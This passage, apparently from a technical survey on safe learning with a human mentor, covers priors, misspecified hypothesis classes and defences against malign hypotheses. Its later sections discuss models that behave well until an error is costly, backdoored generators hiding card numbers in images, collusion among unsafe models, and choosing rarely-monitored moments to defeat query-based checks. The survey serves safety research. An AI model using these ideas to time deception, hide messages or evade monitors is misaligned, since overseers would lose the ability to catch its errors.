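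Neural networks don't provide a neutral prior either. A participant in *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* considers using networks with random weights and making them infinite to avoid choosing a size. But infinitely wide networks lose their internal features, and the output of infinitely deep ones no longer depends on the input. The designer therefore has to choose a finite size, and that choice affects which hypotheses are likely under the prior.

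### Neth's dilemma

Solomonoff prediction attempts a universal prior by considering every program for a universal computer and giving shorter programs more weight. The resulting prior depends on the choice of computer, and no algorithm can calculate it exactly.

Defenders reply that predictions from Solomonoff priors based on different computers almost surely converge as data accumulate, because each prior gives positive probability to everything the others do. They add that although nobody can compute these priors, people can approximate them, for example by stopping the search for short programs after a fixed time.

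Neth argues that the two answers don't work together, because computable approximations need not come to agree. The argument uses a construction by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Take any computable predictor of a sequence of zeros and ones, and write a program that does the following:

1. Run the predictor on the sequence so far.
2. Output whichever digit it considers less likely, or either one if they are equally likely.
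3. Repeat.

The predictor never gives the next digit more than a 50% chance, so the probability it assigns to the first $n$ digits is at most $2^{-n}$, apart from rounding in its calculations, and tends to zero. Yet a simple program produces the sequence, so a universal predictor should eventually learn it.

Every computable prior therefore rules out some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Neth cites a theorem by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior allows something another rules out, the first must assign positive probability to the two moving towards total disagreement as both are updated on the same evidence.

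One could reply that the agent's real prior is a Solomonoff prior, and that the approximations are only tools for calculating its probabilities. Neth accepts that this would solve the problem but doubts that a physical agent can have a prior it can't compute.

Solomonoff called his method a "gold standard" that practical systems could approximate. Sterkenburg thinks this gives designers little guidance, because for any computable method, one can pick a universal computer and a time limit that make it count as an approximation. Every approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the reason for choosing Solomonoff's method as the standard.

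Even the exact prior wouldn't reliably protect a learner from irreversible errors, because agreement in the long run doesn't prevent a fatal error on the eleventh request. A designer who chooses a small class of plausible policies makes stronger assumptions, but other people can examine them.

### When the truth has no prior weight

If the true hypothesis has a prior of zero, its posterior stays at zero whatever the learner sees. Bengio and colleagues note that, with independent data from one distribution, the posterior then generally concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest relative entropy (KL divergence) to the truth. This measure averages over cases, so a large error on a rare case can count for less than a small error on a common one.

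Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare condition that makes a drug much more dangerous. The learner sees every patient's outcome and has two hypotheses, both false:

| | Chance of a bad reaction, ordinary patients | Chance of a bad reaction, patients with the condition | Relative entropy per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 10% | 90% | 0 |
| Hypothesis A | 10% | 10% | 0.002 nats |
| Hypothesis B | 20% | 90% | 0.037 nats |

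Hypothesis A is closer to the truth on average, so the posterior concentrates on it. With equal priors, the odds for A are typically about $10^{15}$ to 1 after 1,000 patients. A plausible set with $\alpha = 10^{-8}$ drops B after about 530 patients, when the learner has seen on average only 0.5 patients with the condition. From then on, the set's worst-case estimate for patients with the condition is 10%.

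More data make this learner more confident but no safer. The posterior doesn't reveal the problem, because its probabilities add up to 1 however badly every hypothesis fits. Under the unanimity rule with noise-free answers, by contrast, the set of surviving hypotheses can become empty, which shows that the hypothesis class is wrong.

Some statisticians slow the updating by raising each likelihood to a power below 1. With a power of 0.1, the learner would keep B for about 5,300 patients. This gives the designer more time to notice the problem, but the posterior still eventually concentrates on A.

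### When credible sets contain the truth

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem gives conditions under which a 95% credible set contains the truth in about 95% of repeated samples, once there are enough data. The model must have a fixed, finite number of parameters, and its predictions must vary smoothly with them. The prior density must be positive near the truth. The posterior then approaches a bell curve centered on a good frequentist estimate, with a width that matches the estimate's standard error.

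How much data is enough depends on the prior. Suppose a doctor approves 30% of requests, but the learner's prior has the weight of 20 earlier answers, 18 of them approvals:

| Answers seen | Chance that the 95% credible interval contains 30% |
|---|---|
| 20 | Less than 0.1% |
| 100 | About 38% |
| 1,000 | About 88% |
| 10,000 | About 94% |

The theorem doesn't apply when the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose there are 10,000 types of request, each with its own approval rate, and the learner gives every rate an independent uniform prior. The doctor approves 90% of requests of each type, and the learner sees one answer per type.

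An approval raises the learner's estimate for that type from 1/2 to 2/3, and a refusal lowers it to 1/3. With 9,000 approvals and 1,000 refusals, the estimated average approval rate is

$$0.9 \times \tfrac23 + 0.1 \times \tfrac13 \approx 63\%.$$

The 95% credible interval runs from 62.9% to 63.8%, far from 90%, and adding more types would only narrow it. Each type's prior looks neutral, but together the 10,000 priors amount to near certainty that the average is about 50%. *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* includes a warning about this kind of accident, in which a prior over a large space contains assumptions nobody intended.

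Diaconis and Freedman showed in 1986 that the problem can persist with unlimited data. If a learner estimates the center of a symmetric distribution of unknown shape using a reasonable-looking prior over shapes, the posterior can concentrate around wrong values. This can't happen with independent data if the class is countable, its hypotheses are distinct and the truth has positive prior probability, as in the theorem by Bengio and colleagues.

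Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten found in 2011 that, in infinite-dimensional models, the coverage of credible sets for an unknown curve depends on how smooth curves drawn from the prior are compared with the true one. If they are much smoother, coverage can fall to zero. If they are rougher, the sets are larger than necessary but usually contain the true curve. For a learner with a mentor, a prior that is too rough is safer than one that is too smooth because it leads to more queries.

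### How frequentist assumptions fail

A hypothesis class that omits the truth is like a prior that gives the truth zero probability. The unanimity rule missed the doctor's exception for patients on blood thinners because its hypothesis class omitted the truth. The safety guarantee of Plaut and colleagues fails similarly if the distance measure ignores something important, such as an allergy.

Conformal methods have the same weakness when the calibration cases come from different conditions than the new cases. Suppose a rule misses the mentor's action for 5% of adults and 50% of children. In a hospital where 10% of patients are children, the overall miss rate is 9.5%, within a target of 10%. In a clinic where 60% are children, the miss rate is 32%. If the designer knows the new share of children, they can give the children's calibration cases more weight, but they can't correct for differences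 that nobody recorded.

### KWIK learning when the class is nearly right

Ordinary KWIK learning assumes that some hypothesis is exactly right. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (Szita and Szepesvári, 2011) allows the best hypothesis to have some error. According to Gangrade and colleagues, that paper's learner must know a limit $\Delta$ on this error, and its predictions may be wrong by slightly more than $2\Delta$.

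The factor of 2 is easiest to see with a finite class and noise-free answers. Suppose some hypothesis is always within $\Delta$ of the truth. When the surviving predictions span at most $2\Delta$, the learner predicts their midpoint, which is within $\Delta$ of the best hypothesis's prediction and so within $2\Delta$ of the truth. When they span more than $2\Delta$, the learner queries. The highest and lowest predictions can't both be within $\Delta$ of the answer, so each query eliminates at least one hypothesis, and the learner still makes at most $|H|-1$ queries.

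Infinite classes are harder because small errors can add up. In the road example, a road with features [1, 1, 1] cost 3 and one with [1, 0, 0] cost 1, so one with [0, 1, 1] had to cost 2. If the linear rule can be wrong by 0.1 on each road, the two observations only narrow its prediction for the third road to between 1.8 and 2.2, and the actual cost to between 1.7 and 2.3. A learner that must be accurate to within 0.2 now has to ask. Szita and Szepesvári found that learning can be substantially slower in this setting, even for simple problems.

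For yes-or-no decisions, Zhang and Chaudhuri assume that the mentor disagrees with some hypothesis in the class on at most $l$ examples. A learner that eventually stops asking may then have to make $l$ errors, as in their case of a mentor who makes up to $l$ exceptions to a single answer. For some infinite classes with Littlestone dimension $d$, that number rises to $l+d$.

The designer could enlarge the class until it probably contains the truth, but may then be unable to prove that the learner will ever stop asking. *reliable prediction* notes that KWIK guarantees are hard to prove for anything more complicated than a small finite set of experts or a class of linear predictors.

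### Weakening the assumptions

Without realizability, a learner can still be compared with the best hypothesis in its class instead of with the truth. The method of Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015) keeps the hypotheses that fit the training data nearly as well as the best-fitting one, and predicts only where they all agree. With high probability, each of its predictions matches that of the best hypothesis in the class. This protects the learner from choosing the wrong hypothesis for lack of data, but if the best available policy ignores blood thinners, the learner will ignore them too.

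*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes a learner that can perform nearly as well as the true rule even when its hypothesis class is slightly wrong. The learner keeps every function whose squared error on the queried examples is within a margin of the lowest. This margin includes an allowance for misspecification that grows with the planned number of examples. The guarantee holds only if the misspecification is no larger than the accuracy the designer asked for, so a designer who wants accuracy to within 1% needs a class that is wrong by at most 1%.

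A third approach, used by Gangrade and colleagues, is to include hypotheses that can abstain and compare the learner with the error-free hypothesis that abstains least. The class always contains the hypothesis that abstains on everything, so an error-free one always exists. The guarantee can be weak, though. With eight hypotheses, a 1% rate of random queries and a 5% chance of failure, their bound allows about 41,500 errors.

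In *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), each hypothesis gives a set of possible answers for every input. One hypothesis might be that the doctor gives doses of up to 4 units, withholds doses above 7, and may do either in between. That hypothesis can be true even if the decision on 6 units depends on something the learner can't see. The learner also predicts a set, and errs if that set omits the actual answer or includes an answer that the true hypothesis excludes. A learner with a mentor could act when its set contains one action and ask when it contains several. The designer still has to decide how much the hypotheses leave open, because a learner that relied on a hypothesis allowing every answer would never be wrong but would always have to ask.

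A Bayesian learner can also use a set of priors instead of one. It updates each prior and asks its mentor for help if any of the resulting posteriors gives too high a probability of error. In the example with ten hypotheses, the designer gave the tenth a prior of 1% and a colleague gave it 30%. With a 5% threshold, a learner that uses both priors would ask its mentor, whereas one that uses only the designer's prior would act.

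The set can't include every possible prior, or the learner may never stop asking. With noisy answers, no hypothesis is ever completely refuted, so some prior always keeps nearly all its weight on the most alarming one. A common compromise takes 95% of the designer's prior and lets the other 5% go anywhere. The highest prior for the tenth hypothesis is then

$$0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 = 5.95\%,$$

so the learner asks. If later evidence favors the other nine by 100 to 1, the highest posterior falls to 0.06% and the learner can act.

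A set of priors protects against giving a hypothesis too little weight, but it doesn't supply hypotheses that the designer never thought of. One Bayesian result holds for any sequence of data, even if every hypothesis is false. Sterkenburg shows that if a hypothesis has prior $w$, the total logarithmic loss of the Bayesian mixture exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most $\ln(1/w)$. For a prior of one in a million, this is 13.8 nats over the whole run. In the example with the rare condition, the mixture loses at most 0.7 nats more than hypothesis A. However, A predicts a 10% risk for patients whose real risk is 90%, so matching its performance doesn't make the learner safe.

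### Checking the choice before and after deployment

A prior sensitivity test measures how far the prior would have to change before the learner made a different decision. Suppose a learner gives a drug only if the probability of harm is below 0.1%. If the evidence favors "harmless" over "harmful" by 1,000 to 1, the learner gives the drug for any prior probability of harm below about 50%. If the evidence favors "harmless" by only 10 to 1, the prior has to be below about 1%, so the decision depends on a number that somebody may have guessed.

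The designer can also test the learner by choosing one hypothesis as the truth, simulating a mentor who follows it, and counting the learner's errors and queries. These tests should include hypotheses with low priors, because an average over truths drawn from the prior can hide failures on unlikely ones. The bandit experiment of Bengio and colleagues had 10,000 episodes and 1,024 possible truths, or about ten episodes for each. To show with 95% confidence that the chance of an error in a run is below 1% for one truth, the designer needs 299 runs without an error. Testing all 1,024 truths this way would take about 306,000 runs, which is feasible for a simulated bandit but not for a robot in a kitchen.

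Some of the planted mentors should follow policies outside the hypothesis class. A designer could simulate the doctor who makes an exception for blood thinners and see whether the learner asks more often, runs out of hypotheses, or keeps giving the wrong dose. Sensitivity tests can't reveal this last failure because they change the weights on the existing hypotheses without adding the missing one.

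After deployment, the designer can compare predictions with outcomes separately for each group. In the example with the rare condition, hypothesis A predicts bad reactions in 10% of all patients, and the true rate is 10.08%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about a million patients. Among patients with the condition, hypothesis A still predicts 10%, but the true rate is 90%, so five such patients are usually enough. If at least three of the five have bad reactions, hypothesis A is very doubtful, because the chance of that would be less than 1% if it were true.

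The learner would need to treat about 5,000 patients to meet five with the condition, and most of those five would be harmed. A simulation with a planted truth could reveal the same error, and a hospital's past records might already contain five such cases. Either check requires someone to suspect that the condition matters. Testing 1,000 groups without suspecting any in particular would produce about nine false alarms at this standard, even if hypothesis A were right about all of them.

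## Guarding against hypotheses that predict well until an error is costly

The false hypotheses in the last few examples misled the learner by accident, and data on the right patients would have corrected them. A malign hypothesis predicts well until an error would be harmful and then predicts wrongly, so its earlier predictions give the learner no warning.

### Why a good record is no protection

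Suppose a hospital's system has seen 10,000 of a doctor's decisions. One of its hypotheses, $m$, makes the same predictions as the true hypothesis $h^*$, except that $m$ predicts the doctor would approve a tenfold dose of morphine on the first night the system works alone.

As in the example with ten hypotheses, the data can't change the odds between these two, because both gave the same probability to every past decision. If $m$ started with twice the prior probability of the true hypothesis, it is still twice as probable after 10,000 decisions.

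Only a case where the two hypotheses differ can count against $m$. Asking the doctor on that first night would refute $m$ without hurting anyone, but if the system follows $m$ instead, it takes the patient's death to refute it. A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* points out that anyone who designed such a hypothesis would make it diverge late, so watching the mentor for a long time doesn't protect against it.

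Calibration doesn't help either. If a conformal rule uses $m$ as its model, $m$ predicts every calibration case correctly and errs only afterwards, so the fatal case isn't exchangeable with the calibration cases.

Simulated tests can help if the hypothesis can't distinguish them from real use. In the discussion of Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), which introduced Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner, Kosoy suggests testing a trained predictor in $n$ simulated environments. If these resemble the real one closely enough, the chance of failure in real use falls to roughly $1/n$. Evan Hubinger, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone can hide the difference from a system capable enough to be useful. Such a system could predict well until its input included something no tester can produce, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody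 is known to have factored.

### Whether a simplicity prior favors malign hypotheses

Somebody could plant a malign hypothesis on purpose, as a backdoor in a model. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that such hypotheses could also arise without any help, and could have much of the weight in the Solomonoff prior, which favors short programs. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, sets out the argument in more detail:

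1. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes only a few bytes.
2. If such a program runs for long enough, intelligent beings may evolve inside it.
3. These beings may work out that their universe is a short program, and that people elsewhere may use the output of short programs to make predictions.
4. They arrange for their universe to output exactly the data that those people have seen, followed by a false prediction at a moment when it will influence an important decision.

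Short programs are often roundabout, so the shortest program that predicts a doctor could do so by simulating another universe, odd as this seems. Xu imagines a version of Python in which the programmer has to type every character ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write almost any program is then to put ordinary Python in quotation marks and add one command that runs it.

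An honest program has to describe our world and then pick out the learner's data. Xu guesses that it takes at least a million bytes to specify an important decision made with this prior, while a universe with intelligent life might take 10 to 1,000 bytes. The simulated beings can also gain an advantage by ignoring everything except the decisions they want to influence. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that suits them, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. Concentrating on those decisions raises the weight of their predictions by a factor of $10^9$ to $10^{12}$, which is equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

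Xu argues that a program that predicts correctly and then switches to wrong predictions need not be longer than one that never switches, because the switch follows from what the simulated beings want and doesn't have to be written into the program.

Cohen objects in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like* that the beings can't see how their universe produces its output. Even if they knew everything else about the program, there might be $3^{80}$ equally likely sets of output instructions, and intelligence wouldn't help them guess which one is used. Christiano answers that they can send the same message in many ways at once. The honest program also needs a set of instructions that happens to read off one particular camera on Earth, which is extremely unlikely too.

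The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) raises a different problem in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. No computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior, so beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but the substitute would favor fast programs, and simulating a universe is very slow. However, *Some problems with making induction benign* suggests that a malign program could reason in general terms about what such beings would do, without simulating anything, and that such a program might be both short and fast.

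In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) no longer rejects the argument and finds it not obviously flawed. A learner with the Solomonoff prior doesn't expect its data to come from a sensor attached to a computer. As far as it knows, they could come from inside a star. The hypothesis that some beings are simulating only decision-makers would explain why the data come from such a sensor, which the learner would otherwise find surprising. But the beings' universe has to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, have a lot of computing power, and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. The hypothesis also loses probability as time passes without any interference. Wyeth guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

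The concern doesn't depend entirely on Solomonoff's prior. In *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, Matolcsi (2024) considers the prior a replaceable part of the argument. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) applies the same reasoning to trained predictors. A predictor may give some probability to its data coming from a simulation, and whoever runs the simulation could then make it predict almost anything.

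Both sides' estimates of program length are guesses. A designer who can't settle the question has good reason to prefer a rule that stays safe even if malign hypotheses have most of the prior probability.

### How the earlier rules cope

Suppose the true hypothesis has a posterior of 1% and predicts that the doctor would reject tonight's dose, while ten malign hypotheses have 9.9% each and predict that the doctor would approve it. The posterior probability that approval is wrong is 1%, so a learner with a 5% credibility threshold gives the dose. A learner with a 0.5% threshold would have asked, but with more malign hypotheses, the truth's posterior could fall below that threshold too.

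Under the unanimity rule, the learner asks its mentor at the critical moment however many malign hypotheses there are, as long as the true hypothesis has not been ruled out, because its prediction then differs from theirs. The same is true of a plausible set, provided its cut-off is low enough to include the true hypothesis.

Plaut and colleagues' distance check would also protect the patient, because the learner won't give a tenfold dose unless the mentor has approved one for a similar patient.

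With the unanimity rule and the plausible set, safety costs queries, because each malign hypothesis can make the learner ask at least once.

### Christiano's hard case

In the discussion of Cohen's post, Christiano describes a worst case. The learner has $N$ hypotheses about a mentor who always gives the same answer in the same situation, and it faces $N$ decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, the trap, all $N-1$ false hypotheses predict the same catastrophic action. On each other decision, a different false hypothesis is wrong and all the rest are right. The learner doesn't know which decision is the trap.

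Suppose a learner has 1,000 hypotheses, and at first 999 of them make the same prediction and one differs. The one that differs may be false, or it may be true, in which case acting on the majority's prediction would cause a catastrophe. The learner can't tell which, so if it must never err, it has to ask. Until the true hypothesis is the one that differs, each answer rules out only one hypothesis. The learner may therefore make as many as 999 queries, or about 500 on average if each hypothesis is equally likely to be true.

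With any 1,000 hypotheses, a learner that always follows the majority makes at most about 10 errors. Here it makes only one, because the trap refutes every false hypothesis at once, but that error is the catastrophe.

A Bayesian learner with equal priors and a 5% credibility threshold does no better. It gives the dissenting hypothesis a probability of 0.1%, which is below the threshold, and follows the majority without asking. If the mentor speaks only when asked, the learner learns nothing and estimates the same 0.1% risk for each of the 1,000 decisions. One of them is the trap, so the learner is certain to cause the catastrophe.

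In general, the number of queries in this case grows in proportion to $1/p(h^*)$. Christiano thinks the prior of a correct model of a person is probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$, so no mentor could answer that many queries.

Cohen agrees with the calculation but calls the situation "pretty preposterous" in practice, because most hypotheses about a person are bad. If the learner's first observation is a paragraph that the mentor wrote, at least half of the hypotheses with a higher prior than the truth would have predicted something else. If every answer removes half of those that remain, about 20 answers are enough to narrow down a million hypotheses. But even at that rate, if the truth has a prior of $2^{-10^{14}}$, the learner would need $10^{14}$ answers, so it would have to learn most of what it knows about people from ordinary data before it starts asking.

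This easy phase ends when all the remaining hypotheses predict well, including any malign ones that will err once an error is costly. After that, Cohen expects the number of queries to depend on the weight of the malign hypotheses relative to the true one.

Whether querying the mentor guards against malign hypotheses also depends on when they err. Cohen thinks that many would err at the same moments, since some moments offer far more influence than others, and a single query at such a moment would refute them all. Spreading out their errors would exhaust the mentor, but the hypotheses that erred first would gain nothing from it. Christiano replies that the learner is almost certain to ask at a moment many hypotheses choose, so a capable malign hypothesis would pick one that fewer choose. If there are two billion malign hypotheses and the learner can make a billion queries, at least one hypothesis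 should succeed at one of the two billion best opportunities.

### Kosoy's margin rule

Kosoy proposes a rule in the same discussion that needs fewer queries if malign hypotheses have little weight in total. It assumes that the truth has a prior of at least $d$ and that all malign hypotheses together have a prior of at most $e$. The mentor is consistent and there are two possible actions. The learner first discards every hypothesis with a prior below $d$, and then does the following at each decision:

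1. Add up the priors of the surviving hypotheses that recommend each action.
2. If one action leads by more than $e$, or no surviving hypothesis recommends the other, take it.
3. Otherwise, query the mentor and delete the hypotheses that were wrong.

Malign hypotheses can add at most $e$ to either side. If an action leads by more than $e$, it would still lead without their support, so the learner acts as it would with only the benign hypotheses. If an action is unopposed, the true hypothesis must be among those that recommend it.

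Kosoy assumes that following the benign majority is safe, even though the majority can be wrong. This seems plausible when benign hypotheses make only ordinary mistakes, but less so when an ordinary mistake can kill a patient. Kosoy also notes that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a benign hypothesis.

The number of queries has two parts. Let $P$ be the total prior of the surviving hypotheses. The learner asks only when the two sides are within $e$ of each other, so the larger side has at most $(P+e)/2$, and at most that much survives the answer. While $P$ is much larger than $e$, each query roughly halves it, so it takes about $\log_2(1/e)$ queries to bring $P$ down to around $e$.

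After that, a query may remove only one hypothesis. But each survivor has a prior of at least $d$, so a total of $e$ has room for at most $e/d$ of them. The number of queries is therefore about

$$\log_2\frac{1}{e} + \frac{e}{d}.$$

With $e = 0.01$ and $d = 0.0001$, this is $7 + 100 = 107$. A more careful count, which allows for the halving being inexact, gives at most 113. The table compares the rule with the unanimity rule, applied to the same hypotheses:

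| Malign total $e$ | Truth's prior $d$ | Margin rule, roughly | Unanimity rule, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 107 | 9,999 |
| 1% | 0.0001% | 10,007 | 999,999 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 14 | 9,999 |

The margin rule saves queries when most of the disagreement comes from benign hypotheses that are merely mistaken. It saves none in Christiano's hard case, where 1,000 hypotheses have equal priors and 999 are malign, so $e$ is 0.999 and $d$ is 0.001. The majority's lead on the first decision is only 0.998, so the learner asks, and it keeps asking just as it would under the unanimity rule.

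Christiano accepts this result for consistent mentors and expects a version for noisy mentors to need about $(e/d)^2$ queries, because a malign hypothesis could then shift its probabilities slightly instead of making one clear error. For the first row of the table, that is 10,000 queries. Cohen is more cautious about extending the result to noisy mentors, since a series of ever smaller probabilities can still add up to infinity.

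### The dispute over $e/d$

The margin rule is useful only if malign hypotheses don't outweigh the truth by too much. Christiano gives significant probability to $e/d$ being $2^{100}$ or more, which would mean about $10^{30}$ queries. If a good model of a person takes a trillion bits, it wouldn't be surprising if the intended model were 100 bits, or one part in ten billion, longer than an effective malign one.

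Cohen's best guess is that the malign model is longer than the benign one. The malign model has to compute both the true prediction and when to depart from it, so the part that computes the truth should be shorter than the whole. Christiano replies that a part can be longer than the whole when written out separately, because a short program can generate and run a longer one as part of its computation.

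Kosoy at first argued that a very high ratio would mean we probably do live in a malign simulation, in which case we would have bigger problems than a learner's errors. Kosoy later withdrew this argument. A hypothesis needs "bridge rules" to connect its account of the world to the learner's observations. A malign-simulation hypothesis explains unusually well why the learner is in a position worth attacking, which makes its bridge rules shorter without making it more likely to be true.

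Kosoy proposes a prior that penalizes complicated physics but allows every hypothesis generous bridge rules without penalty, so malign simulations lose their advantage. Christiano worries that an attacker could exploit any remaining gap between this prior and the right one. Kosoy thinks that most gaps would reduce the weights of the malign hypotheses and the truth by about the same factor, leaving their ratio roughly unchanged.

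Nobody has measured $e/d$ for any realistic learner. The designer has to supply both numbers, and nothing warns them if a guess is too optimistic. If the true $e$ is 5% and the designer enters 1%, malign hypotheses can give a catastrophic action a lead of more than 1%, and the learner then takes that action without asking.

### When every system asks at once

Kosoy's rule also assumes that asking is never dangerous. Christiano questions this, because systems with similar priors may all stop to ask at the same time.

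Suppose 10,000 hospitals use the same system, and a malign hypothesis starts to err when a heatwave fills the emergency departments. All 10,000 systems detect that their hypotheses disagree and defer to doctors on the same afternoon, when the doctors have the least time. Patients may die waiting for a decision even though each system's guarantee holds.

Kosoy would start with a single AI project and have it research how to organize a world with many such systems. That avoids the problem for the first system but doesn't help a designer who already has 10,000 hospitals to serve. That designer would have to plan the mentors' capacity for the peak number of simultaneous queries, which an average query rate doesn't measure.

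### Consensus sampling

The margin rule requires two priors that nobody knows, and the learner must keep many hypotheses running. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) uses a few separate models and no prior. The method assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe but does not require knowing which. The others can be arbitrarily bad and still have perfect records.

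Their method needs to draw outputs from each model and to calculate the probability that each model gives to any output. For a given prompt, it does the following:

1. Pick one of the $k$ models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each model gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest of these figures, divided by the average of all $k$.
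4. If it is rejected, try again, up to $R$ times in all. After $R$ rejections, abstain.

A learner with a mentor would query instead of abstaining.

The method almost never accepts an output that only one model is likely to produce. Suppose there are three models and $s = 2$. If the models give an ordinary answer probabilities of 8%, 10% and 12%, the method accepts it with probability $9/10$. If two models give a dangerous answer a probability of one in a million and the third gives it 50%, the method accepts it with a probability of about 0.0006%.

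The risk bound takes only a few lines to prove. In each round, the chance of drawing an output $y$ is the average of all $k$ probabilities for it. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average, so the chance of returning $y$ in one round is exactly the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. This can't be more than the average over any $s$ models, including the $s$ safest. Adding up over all unsafe outputs and at most $R$ rounds gives

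$$\Pr(\text{unsafe output}) \le R \times (\text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}).$$

If the two safest models each have a risk of one in a million and $R = 10$, the combined risk is at most one in 100,000. Choosing one of the three models at random could give a risk of one in three. The bound holds for every possible set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

With $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, the method returns each output with the lowest probability that any of the $k$ models gives it. Cohen and colleagues' imitation learner uses the same rule, with its plausible set in place of the $k$ models. The method also has the same weakness, because one bad model can make it abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others would produce. A larger $s$ limits this, but the designer then has to trust more of the models.

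The assumption that $s$ models are safe replaces the assumption that the truth has enough prior weight, but it can also fail. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than $k - s$ models to defeat the method, but that some "jailbreak" prompts already work on many models at once. Models that share training data could also share malign behavior.

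### Why overlap matters

The method abstains, returning nothing, if the safe models rarely produce the same outputs. Their overlap is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any of them gives to each one. With three models, of which two are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining is at most $0.9^R$, or 35% for $R = 10$ and 12% for $R = 20$, but doubling $R$ also doubles the risk bound. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case multiple of the safe models' risk. This bound on abstention holds only if a majority of the models are safe.

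Two models that write equally good essays almost never assign similar probabilities to the same essay, because small differences, such as a preference for certain punctuation, add up over a long text. Agreement is much easier when the models choose between a few actions. If two safe models approve a request with probabilities of 90% and 80%, they overlap by 0.8 on approving and 0.1 on not approving, for a total of $0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9$. Consensus sampling therefore suits a learner that gives or withholds a drug better than one that writes a treatment plan.

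For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the models towards one standard distribution. For example, several large models could each write short hints, and a small model that is unlikely to hide anything would use them to write the answers. They leave this mostly to future work.

Bad models can influence each output by at most $\log_2(R+1)$ bits beyond what the safe models would have produced, which is 2 bits for $R = 3$. This guarantee covers one prompt at a time, and the bits add up over many prompts.

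### Experiments and a follow-up

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random 64-bit strings. Two safe sources produced almost uniform strings, and an unsafe one hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in each string. The method suppressed long secrets much more strongly than short ones, as the bound implies. A random string contains a given one-bit secret half the time, so comparison with safe sources cannot make that secret rare.

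They then used an image generator, Janus-Pro-7B, on 30 prompts such as "a lighthouse during a storm". Two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit card number in images that looked just as normal. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. Choosing a source at random would therefore return an image with a hidden number a third of the time.

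The expected abstention rates below follow from the design. The two ordinary sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and each round had about a 50% chance of returning an image.

| Rounds $R$ | Expected abstention | Observed abstention | Images with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 37% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 25% | 23% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 12.5% | 10% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 6% | 0% | 0 of 30 |

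Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the test was easy. Separately trained safe models would overlap far less than those in the test. The unsafe source also gave a probability of 100% to its own image and 0% to everything else, which made that image very easy to reject.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the method for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable when unsafe models collude. These models can give safe outputs very low probabilities, which makes the method reject those outputs more often and raises the relative chance of an unsafe one. The paper's alternative never abstains. After $R$ rejections, it takes the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the highest total probability under the $k-s$ most confident models. In the paper's experiments, this was safer and more useful than the original method and about as fast.

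Its risk bound has an extra term, the chance of $R$ rejections multiplied by the chance that the final choice is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as $R$ grows, but it may not be small for a realistic $R$. If each round has a 10% chance of acceptance and $R = 10$, the method uses the final choice in 35% of cases. With $R = 1$, the method returns the first output it draws even if it rejects that output, so it is no safer than picking a model at random. A chatbot company may accept that risk to avoid refusing its users, but a learner with a mentor can ask for help after $R$ rejections.

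## What each rule costs to compute, and what approximation does to its guarantee

Consensus sampling compares only a few models. Most of the other rules refer to every hypothesis in a class, which may be too large for a computer to enumerate. If it is, the learner has to approximate, and the usual approximations invalidate a step in the proof that the rule is safe.

### From sorting scores to checking agreement

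Conformal prediction needs the least computation of these rules. The designer runs the model once on each calibration case, sorts the scores and keeps one number as the threshold. An ordinary laptop can sort a million scores in about a second, though getting a million answers from the mentor takes far more effort. After that, each decision takes one run of the model and a few comparisons.

How much computation the unanimity rule needs depends on the class. For the dose limits, the learner only has to store the largest dose the doctor gave and the smallest one the doctor withheld, and it asks about anything in between.

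Checking whether the surviving rules agree also takes little computation when the rules are conjunctions. The learner keeps a list of the conditions that held every time the mentor acted. If all of them hold now, every surviving rule recommends acting. If only some hold, the learner looks for a past case in which those same conditions held but the mentor didn't act. If there is one, every surviving rule recommends not acting. Otherwise the surviving rules disagree, and the learner asks. With 40 possible conditions, this takes a few dozen comparisons per past case, but the learner may have to ask about a million times.

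A small change to a class can make the check much harder. Suppose the mentor acts whenever a weighted sum of a patient's measurements exceeds some limit. The learner can use linear programming, a fast standard method, to search for weights that fit every past answer and put the current patient above the limit, and then for weights that fit those answers but put the patient at or below it. If both exist, the learner asks the mentor.

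Now suppose the mentor acts only when two such sums both exceed their limits. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any pair of sums fits a given set of answers is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. A fast way to check whether all the pairs that fit the answers so far agree on the next one would solve this problem quickly too. One could add the answers one at a time and run the check before each. If the remaining pairs ever all predict the opposite of the next answer, no pair fits the whole set; otherwise some pair does.

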